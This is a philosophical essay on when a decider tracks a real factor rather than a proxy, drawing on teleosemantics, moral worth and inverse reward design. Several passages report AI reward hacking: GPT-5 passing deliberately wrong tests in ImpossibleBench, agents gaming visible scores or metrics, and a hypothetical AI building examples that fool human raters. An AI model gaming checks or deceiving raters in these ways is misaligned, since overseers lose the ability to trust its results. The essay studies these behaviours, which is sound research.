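A neural network acquires its inner states through training, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce its errors. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, applies teleosemantics to interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal parts represent. Suppose a network contains a pattern of activity for horses, and a cow at night sometimes sets it off. A researcher who looks only at correlations will conclude that the pattern stands for a mixture of horses and cows at night. Wentworth suggests that it may stand for horses alone and that the network is sometimes wrong. To find out, the researcher would have to examine what training optimised the pattern to do, as well as what it does now. Wentworth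 does not commit to this theory of function, but values it as an attempt to explain error at all.

Correlations become less informative as networks grow. *The Concept of Representation in ML* cites a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues showing that larger models have more opportunities to correlate with any given property by chance. When they corrected for this, many reported similarities between different models disappeared. The history of a pattern of activity, and its role in producing the network's output, could help distinguish what it represents from what it matches by accident.

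One reader of the dialogue objected that selection may never have acted against the error. If nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, having a horse detector that would respond to one never put anyone at a disadvantage. A defender of selected effects can reply that the detector's function depends on what explained its past successes, and horses explained them whether or not any cows turned up. The same reader suggested looking to future selection instead, so that responding to the cow would be a malfunction if it was going to be selected against, for example because a friend would point out the horns. But it would be odd if whether someone is mistaken tonight depended on whether they meet a knowledgeable friend tomorrow.

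Another reader would define error through prediction. If the horse state leads someone to expect a horse when they shine a torch at the animal, but they see a cow, they were wrong. This definition doesn't depend on history, and it covers mistakes that never affected anyone's survival, such as taking a comet for a star. But the expectation also has content, so a complete theory would still have to explain what makes it about horses.

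A third objection is specific to networks. Training adjusts a network according to the performance of the whole, so a part that responds to horses and some cows may do no harm if a later part corrects it. One commenter imagined a network that recognizes things accurately even though each component responds to a mixture such as horses, cows at night, submarines and tarantula legs. The objection shows that a researcher cannot assign a function to a part by looking at that part alone. It does not show that the parts have no functions, since evolution also selects whole animals, and hearts still have functions.

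### Whether training selects for the label

In ordinary supervised training, the algorithm compares a network's output with a label somebody has attached to each example, not with the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) holds that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in minimising the training loss, the measure of error. If so, a network trained to detect infection may have only the function of matching its labels.

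We can test this with another invented hospital. It trains a network on the records of 1,000 patients, 300 of whom have a bacterial infection, and labels each record with the patient's culture result. Sixty of the infected patients took antibiotics before giving their samples, which made their cultures negative. Every other culture was correct.

| Candidate network | Agreement with infection | Agreement with the labels |
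|---|---|---|
| Reports infection in all 300 infected patients | 100% | 94% |
| Reports no infection in the 60 already taking antibiotics | 94% | 100% |

If the records mention the earlier antibiotics, training will push the network towards the second row. The training selects for predicting culture results, so calling the network an infection detector would misdescribe what it was trained to do.

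But suppose the 60 cultures failed at random, leaving no trace in the records. No network could then learn which infected patients would have negative cultures. The best strategy would be to detect infection, since 80% of infected patients have a positive culture and no uninfected patient does. The labels still cause every adjustment, but the network predicts them well because it has a state that responds to infection. The output may have the function of matching the label while a state inside the network has the function of responding to infection.

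Coelho Mollo and Millière argue similarly about language models. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next word or part of a word, from ultimate functions that these predictions may serve. Their clearest example is Othello-GPT, a network that other researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. It developed internal states corresponding to whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces, or held an opponent's. When researchers altered these states to "flip" a piece, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Keeping track of the board helped the network predict moves, so on this view its states acquired the function of representing the board, even though no training label described the board.

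Ordinary text is less orderly than Othello, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction alone to produce such functions only in limited domains. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that a function directed at the world is hard to find in this first stage of training. Williams reaches a similar conclusion by supposing that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to state the facts, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Training on prediction would not correct this answer, because it adjusts the model only by which word came next.

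Williams thinks later training changes this, and so do Coelho Mollo and Millière. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further adjustments to the model. Williams argues that if the people prefer true answers, a false answer loses *because* it is false, so the model can acquire the task of answering truthfully.

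Williams's own example can be used against this argument. People who had not heard about Kraków would reward the answer "Warsaw", so their approval drives the adjustment, and truth matters only when it affects what they approve of. The best defence is to apply the argument about random and systematic errors one subject at a time. If people approved of correct answers about capitals because they knew the capitals, the facts help explain why the model's states survived training. On subjects where people shared a misconception, training selected for agreeing with it. A single model could then have the functions of tracking the truth about geography and tracking popular opinion about something else.

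Experiments could help show which of these functions a state has. Williams suggests altering a model's internal states to correspond more closely either to the real capitals or to the patterns of words, and seeing which change improves its performance more. The two differ for Australia, whose capital is Canberra but whose name often occurs with "Sydney". Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. When they pushed two models' internal states away from the values corresponding to a city's true latitude and longitude, the models became worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that they did not test the competing pattern of words, and that they scored the answers against the facts although the models had been trained only to predict text.

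Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of connection to the world matters, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's states have "alien" contents, which follow whatever mattered for prediction or reward and match no human concept. In the paper, they dismiss traditional worries about whether content is determinate, because they think a theory of representation should be judged as a scientific explanation. That may be reasonable for deciding whether a model represents anything beyond text, but it is less satisfactory for deciding between a factor and its excellent proxy, since both can lie outside the text and explain the model's success almost equally well.

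### Identical systems with different histories

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, would talk like Davidson and fool his friends. But Swampman has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything, so on standard versions of teleosemantics, which take function to depend on history, his inner states have no functions and are not about anything.

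Neural networks make the case less fanciful. Suppose that two teams start with identical networks and train them on the same 1,000 records in the same order. One team labels the records using cultures and the other using the blood marker. By chance, the cultures and the marker agree about every patient. The labels are therefore the same, every adjustment is the same, and the teams end up with identical networks. Yet the historical view seems to imply that the first has the function of responding to infection and the second the function of responding to the marker. If both networks then follow the marker at the second hospital, the first is wrong about 353 patients and the second about none, although they give the same verdict on every patient. (Dennett's drink machine was a single device whose errors changed when its purpose did.)

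Defenders of the view can accept this. Some properties do depend on history. An exact copy of someone's daughter, for example, would not be their daughter. Millikan and Neander argue that people who think Swampman has thoughts are mistaken, just as someone in 1700 might have wrongly thought there could be water without H₂O. David Papineau replies that teleosemantics describes what thoughts are in the actual world, so an imaginary creature cannot refute it. That reply does not help with the two networks, because anybody could build them. Shea takes a middle position, on which Swampman has no settled contents at first but acquires them as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from the results.

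Bence Nanay avoids the problem by removing history from the definition. On his theory, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's states can then have functions from the start, and if the theory can be extended to networks, two identical networks in the same situation would have the same functions. But this gives up the historical answer to Fodor and brings back the question of which counterfactual situations count.

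Under the historical definition, knowing what a network tracks may tell us very little about how it will behave. Only the network built by the team that used cultures has the function of detecting infection, but either network would lead to the same unnecessary antibiotics for a patient with a viral illness and a raised marker.

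## The view that the line lies in how the decider treats the proxy

On the historical view, two identical networks can track different things. The fourth answer rules this out, at least for networks in the same surroundings, because it makes what a decider tracks depend on how the decider treats the proxy now. A decider tracks the factor F if it uses the proxy P as evidence of F and would stop relying on P if it learned that the two were no longer correlated. A decider that tracks P would still rely on P after learning this.

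### Signs, means and ends

Suppose three students each get a high mark in chemistry and then discover that the examiner added up the marks wrongly. Ada wanted to know whether she understood chemistry, so the mark no longer interests her. Ben needed it for a university place, and is content as long as the university never finds out. Carl wanted a high mark, and he still has one. Ada's concern with the mark was evidential, because she cared about it as a sign of something else. Ben cared about it as a means, and Carl's concern was final, meaning he cared about it for its own sake.

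The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains intrinsic value as the value a thing has "for its own sake" and counts all other value as extrinsic, which puts signs and means in the same class. But people treat signs and means differently. Ben could get what he wants by altering his mark, but Ada would learn nothing from a mark she had altered herself.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test for whether an agent values something for its own sake or only for what it leads to. In the paper's example, a mouse on an icy strip can go left or right, and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is usually on the right. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slipped the wrong way, and the mouse knew this, it would start choosing left. But if its position no longer affected whether it got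 the cheese, it would stop adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a means to the cheese.

The same method works for signs if we break a different link. To find out whether a doctor cares about the marker as a sign of infection, we make the marker unrelated to infection and ensure that the doctor knows this.

### Two doctors hear about a virus

Suppose the two doctors with identical records both move to the second hospital. One follows a rule about the marker, and the other uses it as a sign of infection. A colleague tells them how often the virus there raises the marker. The doctor following the rule still treats all 647 patients with a positive result. The other works out that a positive result now means only a 46% chance of infection.

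The second doctor may still prescribe the same way as the first. If an unnecessary course of antibiotics were as bad as a missed infection, she would withhold the drug at a 46% chance of infection. But if a missed infection were more than about 1.2 times as bad (350 divided by 297), she would treat every patient with a positive marker, and the two doctors' records would match again. Their prescribing would differ once the hospital offered the DNA test from the earlier example. About 349 of the 647 patients would test negative for bacterial DNA, and the second doctor would stop treating them because only 6 would have an infection, while the first doctor would continue.

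So it is a simplification to say that a decider with an evidential concern would drop the proxy. She gives it as much weight as it currently deserves, which may be less than before but not zero. She should ignore it completely only in a case like the tampering, where every patient's marker comes out positive.

The test can also mislead in both directions. A doctor who cares only about infection may keep using the marker because she doesn't believe the news, while one who cares only about following rules may drop it because another rule requires her to obey the head of department.

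The same ambiguity arises in experiments on language models. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered programming tests so that they contradicted the written description of what the program should do. Passing the tests is normally an excellent proxy for writing a correct program, but here a model could pass only by violating the description. On one set of short problems, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time under loose instructions, but only 1% of the time when told to look for flawed tests, stop, and explain what was wrong with them. On larger programming tasks, the rate was still 54% under similarly strict instructions, though it fell to 9% when the model could flag a task for a human and quit.

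GPT-5 therefore behaved like the second doctor in one setting and often like the first in another. Even the 1% is hard to interpret, because the strict instructions included both a warning that the tests might be wrong and an order not to write code just to pass them. A model that was only following instructions would also have changed its behaviour.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had models play simple grid games in which the visible score differed from a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. In one game, a boat is meant to complete laps but can also collect points by moving back and forth over a single tile. Telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from about −9 to 22, roughly half the maximum. In another game, a model got an excellent hidden score for not resisting shutdown, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken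 the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

### Stated rewards as evidence

AI researchers developed a formal version of the fourth answer for systems that maximise a reward, a numerical score for how good an outcome is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what each outcome is worth. The robot does not take on the human's desires, so if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should help them get coffee, not want coffee itself. In the best joint strategy, the robot needs only the current state of the world and its beliefs about what the human wants, so the human's past actions matter only as evidence of what they want.

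In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.52. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But if the robot initially thought every value of *θ* equally likely, it would infer from two paperclips that *θ* was probably well above a half and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human made one of each, the robot would infer that the human was almost indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human would therefore lose 0.04 on the first two items and gain 3.2 on the robot's. This works only because the robot treats the two items as evidence about *θ* and not as a pattern to copy.

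*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to the reward itself. Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind, and may leave out something that matters elsewhere. The robot therefore treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers are more likely to choose a reward if following it would produce better results, judged by the true reward, in the situations they had in mind.

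### A calculation with two hypotheses

Suppose the designers of a prescribing system had only the first hospital in mind, and gave the system one point for every verdict that matches the marker. They may want its verdicts to match the marker itself, or to match infection. For simplicity, assume they could have stated only two rewards, one for matching the marker and one for matching infection.

1. Before looking at the stated reward, the system gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5.
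2. At the first hospital, following the marker would truly earn 1 point per patient if the designers want the marker matched, and 0.99 if they want infection matched. Following infection would earn 0.99 and 1.
3. The probability that the designers state a particular reward is proportional to e raised to the power *β* times the points it truly earns. The number *β* measures how good they are at designing rewards. If *β* is 10, they state the marker with probability 0.525 if that is what they want, and 0.475 if they want infection.
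4. Because the hypotheses began equal, Bayes' theorem gives them probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475.

The stated reward has barely changed the probability the system assigns to each aim, because either aim would have produced almost the same results at the first hospital. At the second hospital, the system encounters a patient who has a positive marker but, according to reliable tests, no infection. It can prescribe the drug, withhold it, or ask the designers what they want, which loses a tenth of a point because of the delay.

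| Action | Value if designers want the marker matched | Value if designers want infection matched | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe | 1 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Withhold | 0 | 1 | 0.475 |
| Ask, then act | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A system that maximises the stated reward considers only the first column of values, so it prescribes the drug. A system that treats the reward as evidence asks the designers what they want. If they reply that they want to treat infections, it withholds the drug from this patient and every similar one.

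Uncertainty alone wouldn't have changed the decision. If the second system couldn't ask, it would compare 0.525 with 0.475 and prescribe, just like the first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, in general, maximising the average over several possible rewards is the same as maximising one reward equal to their mean. They therefore made their robot cautious by having it choose the route that would do best under the worst of the plausible rewards.

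The result also depends on how reliable the system assumes its designers are. If *β* were above about 220, the system would assign a probability of more than 90% to their having meant what they wrote, and would prescribe without asking, as a system that takes the reward literally would.

A second stated reward can help if it is written for an environment where the marker and infection often differ. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and treats them all as independent evidence about one true reward. Suppose the designers also wrote a reward for the second hospital and chose to match infection there. The marker and infection differ for 353 of every 1,000 patients in that hospital, so this choice is much stronger evidence of what the designers want. With *β* still at 10, the probability that they want infection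 matched rises from 0.475 to about 0.97, and the system withholds the drug without asking.

### Experiments and later work

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues tested inverse reward design on small maps. The designer wanted a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and the maps she had in mind contained no lava. On the test maps, 5% of the squares were lava. A robot that optimised her reward as written often drove over them. Any penalty for lava, or none, would have led to the same behaviour on the original maps. The robot using inverse reward design took this into account and avoided the lava.

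A version closer to the problem of excellent proxies gave the robot two sensors that always agreed on the original maps. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot sometimes went to the lava, while the cautious robot usually went to a target that both sensors recognised. But the cautious robot avoided lava because it was unexpected, not because it had discovered that lava was bad. Its designers admit that it would have avoided an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason.

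Later researchers still use the cooperative games, often calling them "assistance games". *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales them up to an environment with about 10^400 possible goals, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the original set-up, in which the human knows the objective and the robot initially does not. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) objects that such games need strong assumptions about how rational people are. Its own method uses uncertainty as another proxy, a warning that the stated reward may be wrong, and doesn't try to infer the true reward exactly.

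### What people value and what they approve of

The AI researcher Nate Soares recalls a related test that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used to describe. An AI that learns from people's ratings considers whether its goal is what people value or what they approve of. To find out, it could construct an example that looks good to people but isn't. They would rate it highly, which would settle the question in favor of approval.

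How the AI treats ratings determines what it can learn from the high score. If it takes its goal to be whatever the ratings reward, the two hypotheses predict different scores for the example, and the high score shows that the goal is approval. If it treats ratings as evidence of what people value, it learns nothing new about their values from the high score, because it designed the example to fool them. It should conclude instead that ratings are unreliable for examples of that kind. An experiment that separates the proxy from the factor will therefore not make a decider that tracks the proxy start tracking the factor, and may even reinforce its reliance on the proxy.

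Soares leaves open whether anyone could run this test with present methods. He uses it to argue that a system's judging ordinary moral dilemmas as people do is weak evidence that it would pursue what people value. In such dilemmas, what people approve of mostly matches what they value, but he expects the two to diverge when a powerful system searches for outcomes that score well.

An AI that treats approval as evidence of value needs some idea of what the approval is evidence *of*. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that this is harder to specify than it seems. In his example, an AI asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures, which don't show that a genocide is taking place in one of them. The person wants there to be no genocide, even one they would never see, so the AI should go by the facts rather than the person's impression of them.

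But people describe what they value using concepts from their own picture of the world, and some of these concepts may not correspond to anything real. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy. There are no ghosts to make happy, and convincing the person that the ghosts are happy isn't a substitute, because the person wants them to actually be happy. Wentworth thinks that many concepts pick out something real, since even an alien could notice that examining one tree helps to predict what others will be like. But there is no general account of which concepts correspond to what, and he regards this as the main conceptual obstacle to aligning AI with human values.

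Suppose a doctor centuries ago took fever as a sign of too much yellow bile, and would have stopped relying on fever if shown that the two didn't go together. The doctor treated the proxy in the right way, but there was no such excess of bile to track. Treating P as evidence is therefore not enough to track F, because the decider's concept of F must also be about F.

### The regress, one level up

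The sceptic can repeat the original argument here. The second doctor can discount the marker because she compares it with what she calls infection. But her concept of infection is another inner state, which responds to cultures, DNA tests and how patients recover. Perhaps she tracks only "whatever the best laboratory test shows", and has moved from a poor proxy to a better one.

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) describe something similar in an automated research system they built to improve a language model's reasoning. The system measured its progress with an internal score and also submitted models to a public leaderboard. In the third round, the internal score rose from 0.84 to 0.93, but the leaderboard score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The system then changed its policy to look for modifications that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score.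 In the next round, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86.

By contrast, *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that raised its score by splitting data into ever smaller clusters until the results were useless. According to the paper, such an agent treats the metric "as ground truth, not as a design choice". Shi and colleagues' system treated its internal score as evidence, but rules it couldn't change made the leaderboard authoritative. It had no similar way to discover that the leaderboard had stopped measuring good reasoning.

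Inverse reward design also stops at a fixed point. Its designers say it can't be expected to work well unless the robot initially gives some probability to the true reward or a reasonable approximation. In the calculation above, the prescribing system considered only the marker and infection. If the system's designers really wanted to relieve suffering, and would leave mild infections untreated, no evidence could have led it to that hypothesis. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of possible rewards that permits Bayesian inference, but someone still has to supply the set.

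*The Specification Trap* (2025) takes the objection further. A utility function ranks all outcomes on a single scale. Assistance games represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. If some human values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, the utility function the robot is trying to estimate doesn't exist.

### Revisable concepts and robustness to news

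The best reply to the regress is that a revisable concept differs from a fixed cue. The 60 infected patients discussed earlier had negative cultures because they had already taken antibiotics. A doctor who identified infection with a positive culture would have to say that none of them was infected. The second doctor can say that the cultures failed, because a DNA test and the patients' symptoms both point to an infection. On another day she might use cultures to show that a batch of DNA tests was faulty. She always relies on some signs, but she would stop relying on any one of them if she learned enough to doubt it.

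This reply distinguishes her from Shi and colleagues' system, but if she could revise everything she believed about infection, it would be unclear why her later concept was still a concept of infection and not of something new. Defenders of the fourth answer need to explain what keeps the concept about infection as the evidence changes. They could appeal to the concept's history, or to the bacteria that caused most of the cases it was developed to explain, but either explanation would rely partly on the other answers.

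Someone who thinks that tracking is only robustness can reply more simply that being ready to revise one's use of a proxy is just being robust to new information. If R includes situations where the doctors hear about the virus and have the DNA test available, only the second doctor tracks infection over R. Kenton and colleagues' test fits this reply well, since it identifies what an agent cares about entirely by how the agent would adapt to changes it knew about. They also point out that the result depends on what we count as part of the system. A thermostat won't adapt if someone turns its heater into a cooler, but a thermostat together with the engineers who would have designed it differently does adapt. Likewise, a program that always follows the marker fails the test, but a hospital that would replace the program passes.

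False information is a problem for this response. Suppose someone at the first hospital wrongly tells both doctors that the virus has arrived. The first doctor ignores this and is still right about 990 patients. The second believes it, and if she has no other test and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, she withholds antibiotics from everyone and is right about only 700. Over a range that includes false reports, the decisions of the doctor who never thinks about bacteria match infection more reliably than those of the doctor who is trying to find out who is infected. A defender of the reduction can accept that the first doctor tracks infection better over that range, or can leave false reports out of R and explain why. On the fourth answer, the second doctor was tracking infection all along, and the false report misled her about who was infected.

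## Whether robustness is enough for genuine tracking

If the doctor misled by the false report was tracking infection all along, tracking and robustness can each occur without the other. A decider might be right across a wide range of situations without tracking the factor, or might track it and still be wrong in many of them.

### A doctor with a guardian

Suppose the doctor who goes by the marker has a guardian in the laboratory. The guardian somehow knows who has an infection, and changes the printed result whenever the marker is misleading. The doctor knows nothing about this and prescribes exactly when the printed result is positive. The guardian changes 10 results in every 1,000 at the first hospital, 353 at the second, and 700 when tampering makes every marker positive. The doctor's prescriptions therefore match infection in every case in all three situations, and the two-test system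 is less accurate in each.

By the reduction's definition, this doctor tracks infection over the widest of the three ranges. But he is doing what he did before the guardian arrived, and he would follow the printed results just as readily if the guardian started making them misleading. It seems more accurate to say that the guardian tracks infection and the doctor benefits.

The case is even more awkward when the guardian doesn't need to intervene. Suppose a patient has an infection, the marker correctly shows it, and the doctor prescribes a drug. If the patient had been uninfected but had a positive marker, the doctor would have withheld the drug, but only because the guardian would have stepped in. The guardian played no part in this patient's treatment, so it would be odd if the guardian's presence in the building determined what the doctor was responding to.

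Moral philosophers discuss a similar case, Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. They ask whether his action has moral worth, meaning whether he deserves credit for doing the right thing. In her 1981 article on the motive of duty, Barbara Herman argues that it doesn't, because his motive is unreliable. *What is the Motive of Duty?* (Pomona College, 2023) explains her view that he would cheat his customers if he could get away with it.

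In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly imagines a world where an invisible hand ensures that the profit motive always leads to right action. A profit-seeking shopkeeper would be reliably honest there, but his honesty still seems accidental to Arpaly, just as it is an accident that someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal is reading a great novel. Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, concludes that no amount of reliability would earn the shopkeeper credit, because the missing link between his motive and the rightness of his act does not concern what would happen in other circumstances.

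### Block's table of answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a team that lists every string that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. A simple machine then picks its replies from the list.

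1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and prints its fourth sentence, and so on.

The list would be far too long for anyone to write, but Block's argument requires only that it be possible. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. He argues that the same method could in principle control a robot. If the robot's sense organs distinguished only finitely many stimuli, there would be finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time, and programmers could list a response to each sequence.

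Block compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies. The person at the other end of the radio has to hear the questions, whereas the machine's programmers finished their work before the conversation began. The guardian is like the person on the radio, since the guardian needs to know about each patient.

A medical version of the machine could use 20 tests, each with a positive or negative result, which gives 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations. Experts decide whether to prescribe for each combination, and the machine looks up their answer. Its prescriptions would match infection as well as the experts' could from the same results, in every situation.

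It is much less obvious that this machine fails to track infection than that Block's machine isn't intelligent. The two-test system is equivalent to a table with four rows, only one of which leads to a prescription. If a four-row table can track infection, it is hard to see why a million-row table could not. The experts deserve the credit for working out what the results mean, but that doesn't settle whether the machine's verdicts respond to infection.

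### Models that match a phenomenon everywhere

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) ask whether scientists can learn how something works by studying a model that predicts it. They begin with neural networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the labels marking left and right on the images. These labels correlated with the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

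Oh and Jin then suppose that a misleading feature, such as how the patient lies on the table, goes with the disease in every population anyone can test. A model that detects the disease and one that detects posture would then make identical predictions in all of those populations. The models would make different predictions for a patient who has the disease but lies as healthy patients do. No such patient ever turns up, so researchers would have to create the case, perhaps by altering an image.

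The reduction handles this well. If R includes the altered image, the models track different things over R, even though nobody has made the image yet and the models' records are the same.

In their last case, two models give the right output for every possible input, but only one has an internal structure that matches the phenomenon. Studying that model would reveal how the phenomenon works, while studying the other would not, and we can't tell from their outputs which is which.

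This is a good argument against inferring structure from success, but it isn't a counterexample to the reduction. Oh and Jin call both models perfect trackers and say that tracking does not require shared structure. Their case would be an objection only if genuine tracking did require it. That would be a demanding condition, since a thermometer can track a room's temperature without being built like a room.

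### Misrepresenting reliably

A decider can also be consistently wrong about something. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici 2012) compares this to an exam that gives the same student much the same score each time but doesn't measure what it is supposed to.

One of her examples is the experience of heaviness. Suppose that when we lift a dictionary, we experience its heaviness as a property it has by itself. The experience actually tracks a relation between the dictionary and the Earth. It is reliable enough to let us pick out the dictionary in a dark room, but because it misrepresents the relation as a property of the dictionary alone, it may lead us to conclude wrongly that the dictionary would be hard to lift on the Moon.

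Mendelovici criticises theories, including those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan, on which a state represents whatever it tracks under favourable conditions. These theories can explain occasional errors as departures from favourable conditions. But a state that always misrepresents can be useful, stable and strongly connected to its cause, so on these theories it is very difficult for such a state to be wrong. The theories also seem to settle too much, since we could conclude from the usefulness of colour experiences that objects really have the colours we experience, without examining any objects.

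Defenders can reply that colour experience represents the surface properties it tracks. Mendelovici answers that introspection, behaviour and facts about the brain are also evidence of what an experience represents, and may indicate that it represents something else.

Her argument is a stronger objection to the step from tracking to representing than to the reduction, since she accepts that the state tracks something. But it also limits what robustness can establish. Suppose the old doctor who believed in yellow bile had a mould that killed bacteria, and gave it to exactly the patients who had infections, thinking it would drain their bile. Under the reduction, his treatment would track infection, but he would not know that he was treating infections.

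Arpaly's reading of Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn* suggests that tracking can survive some misunderstanding of this kind. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong to do so. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he doesn't recognise this as a moral reason. Still, Huck sees Jim as a person, whereas the old doctor has no conception of bacteria.

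### Dispositions that vanish or stay hidden

C. B. Martin's paper *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994) challenges the idea that having a disposition just means that a certain counterfactual is true. For example, a live wire seems to be one that would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it. Martin imagines a device, the electro-fink, that senses when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and instantly makes the wire live. The counterfactual is true, but the wire is dead until something touches it. The device can also do the reverse and make a live wire go dead whenever anything touches it.

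Real devices can behave like this. In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that ran the emissions controls fully only during official tests. Anyone who judged the cars by how they would perform in a test would have been wrong about their emissions on the road.

A disposition can also remain while something blocks its effect, which philosophers call masking. A glass wrapped in thick foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone dropped it.

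Tracking can be hidden in the same ways. Suppose a doctor normally weighs all the evidence of infection, but her hospital requires doctors to follow the marker during an audit. If R contains only audited situations, her verdicts match the marker perfectly and she appears not to track infection. At another hospital, a doctor judges correctly who needs antibiotics, but a faulty computer sends her prescriptions to the wrong patients. In both cases, the verdicts we observe are misleading about how the doctor decides.

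### Doing the right thing once

Herman's work on moral worth also suggests that someone can respond to a factor without doing so robustly. She thinks an act done from duty can have moral worth even if the person would have failed to do their duty in other circumstances. Isserow (2019) explains in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident* that Herman and others hold that considering those circumstances confuses the worth of an action with the virtue of the person who performed it.

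Markovits (2010) shares this view in *Acting for the Right Reasons*. In her example, a dog-lover risks her life to save a group of strangers. She would have saved her dog instead if it had also been in danger, but this hardly means she deserves no credit for saving the strangers.

Herman, Markovits and Arpaly disagree about which motive a person needs to deserve credit for acting rightly. For Herman, the person must care about whether the act is right. Markovits and Arpaly require only that the person act for the reasons that make it right, such as someone's need for help. Arpaly's Huck therefore deserves credit on their view but not on Herman's. None of them gives the shopkeeper credit, because he cares neither about fairness nor about what makes it important.

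However, Herman seems to rely on counterfactuals elsewhere. To show that sympathy isn't enough, she describes a person who wants to help someone struggling with a heavy object outside a museum. The same desire would lead this person to help an art thief. Isserow asks how Herman can use this to criticise sympathy if what the person would do in other circumstances doesn't matter.

Isserow answers that counterfactuals can reveal a person's motives without determining the worth of the act. Suppose someone dives into a river to save a poodle. The rescue is no less worthy because they would have left a heavier dog to drown. If they would have stayed on the bank with nobody watching, that does seem to matter, but only because it suggests that they really wanted admiration.

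Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, disagrees and makes modest robustness a condition of moral worth. The person must have acted for the right reasons, and must be someone who would also do so in a range of similar situations. Even this doesn't support the reduction, because Fearnley's condition already contains the idea of acting for a reason, which the reduction is supposed to explain. Robust behaviour alone would not satisfy the condition.

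We can adapt Herman's point to the hospital. Near the end of a night shift, a doctor sees a negative marker but works out from the symptoms that the patient has an infection. If she had been slightly more tired, she would have relied on the marker. It seems clear that she responded to the infection, even though her response was fragile.

### Holding the mechanism fixed

Defenders of the reduction can answer many of these cases by changing what they vary. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the idea they need in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Suppose someone has secretly put a device in Jones's brain that will force him to vote for a certain candidate if he is about to do anything else. Jones votes for the candidate for his own reasons, so the device never activates. He could not have voted differently, yet he seems responsible for his vote.

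Fischer and Ravizza explain this by asking how the process that actually produced the vote would have responded to different reasons. Jones's ordinary deliberation might have led him to another candidate if the device had not been there. What matters is therefore the responsiveness of the mechanism that operated, and not everything that would have happened to Jones. (Nozick made a similar move when he tied his conditions to a method of forming beliefs.)

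We can do the same with the guardian. The doctor's verdict came from his habit of following the printed marker. If we keep that habit and remove the guardian, his verdicts are only as accurate as the marker. He then doesn't track infection over the wider ranges, which is the answer critics wanted. Likewise, if we keep the shopkeeper's desire for profit but remove the invisible hand, he will overcharge his customers whenever it pays.

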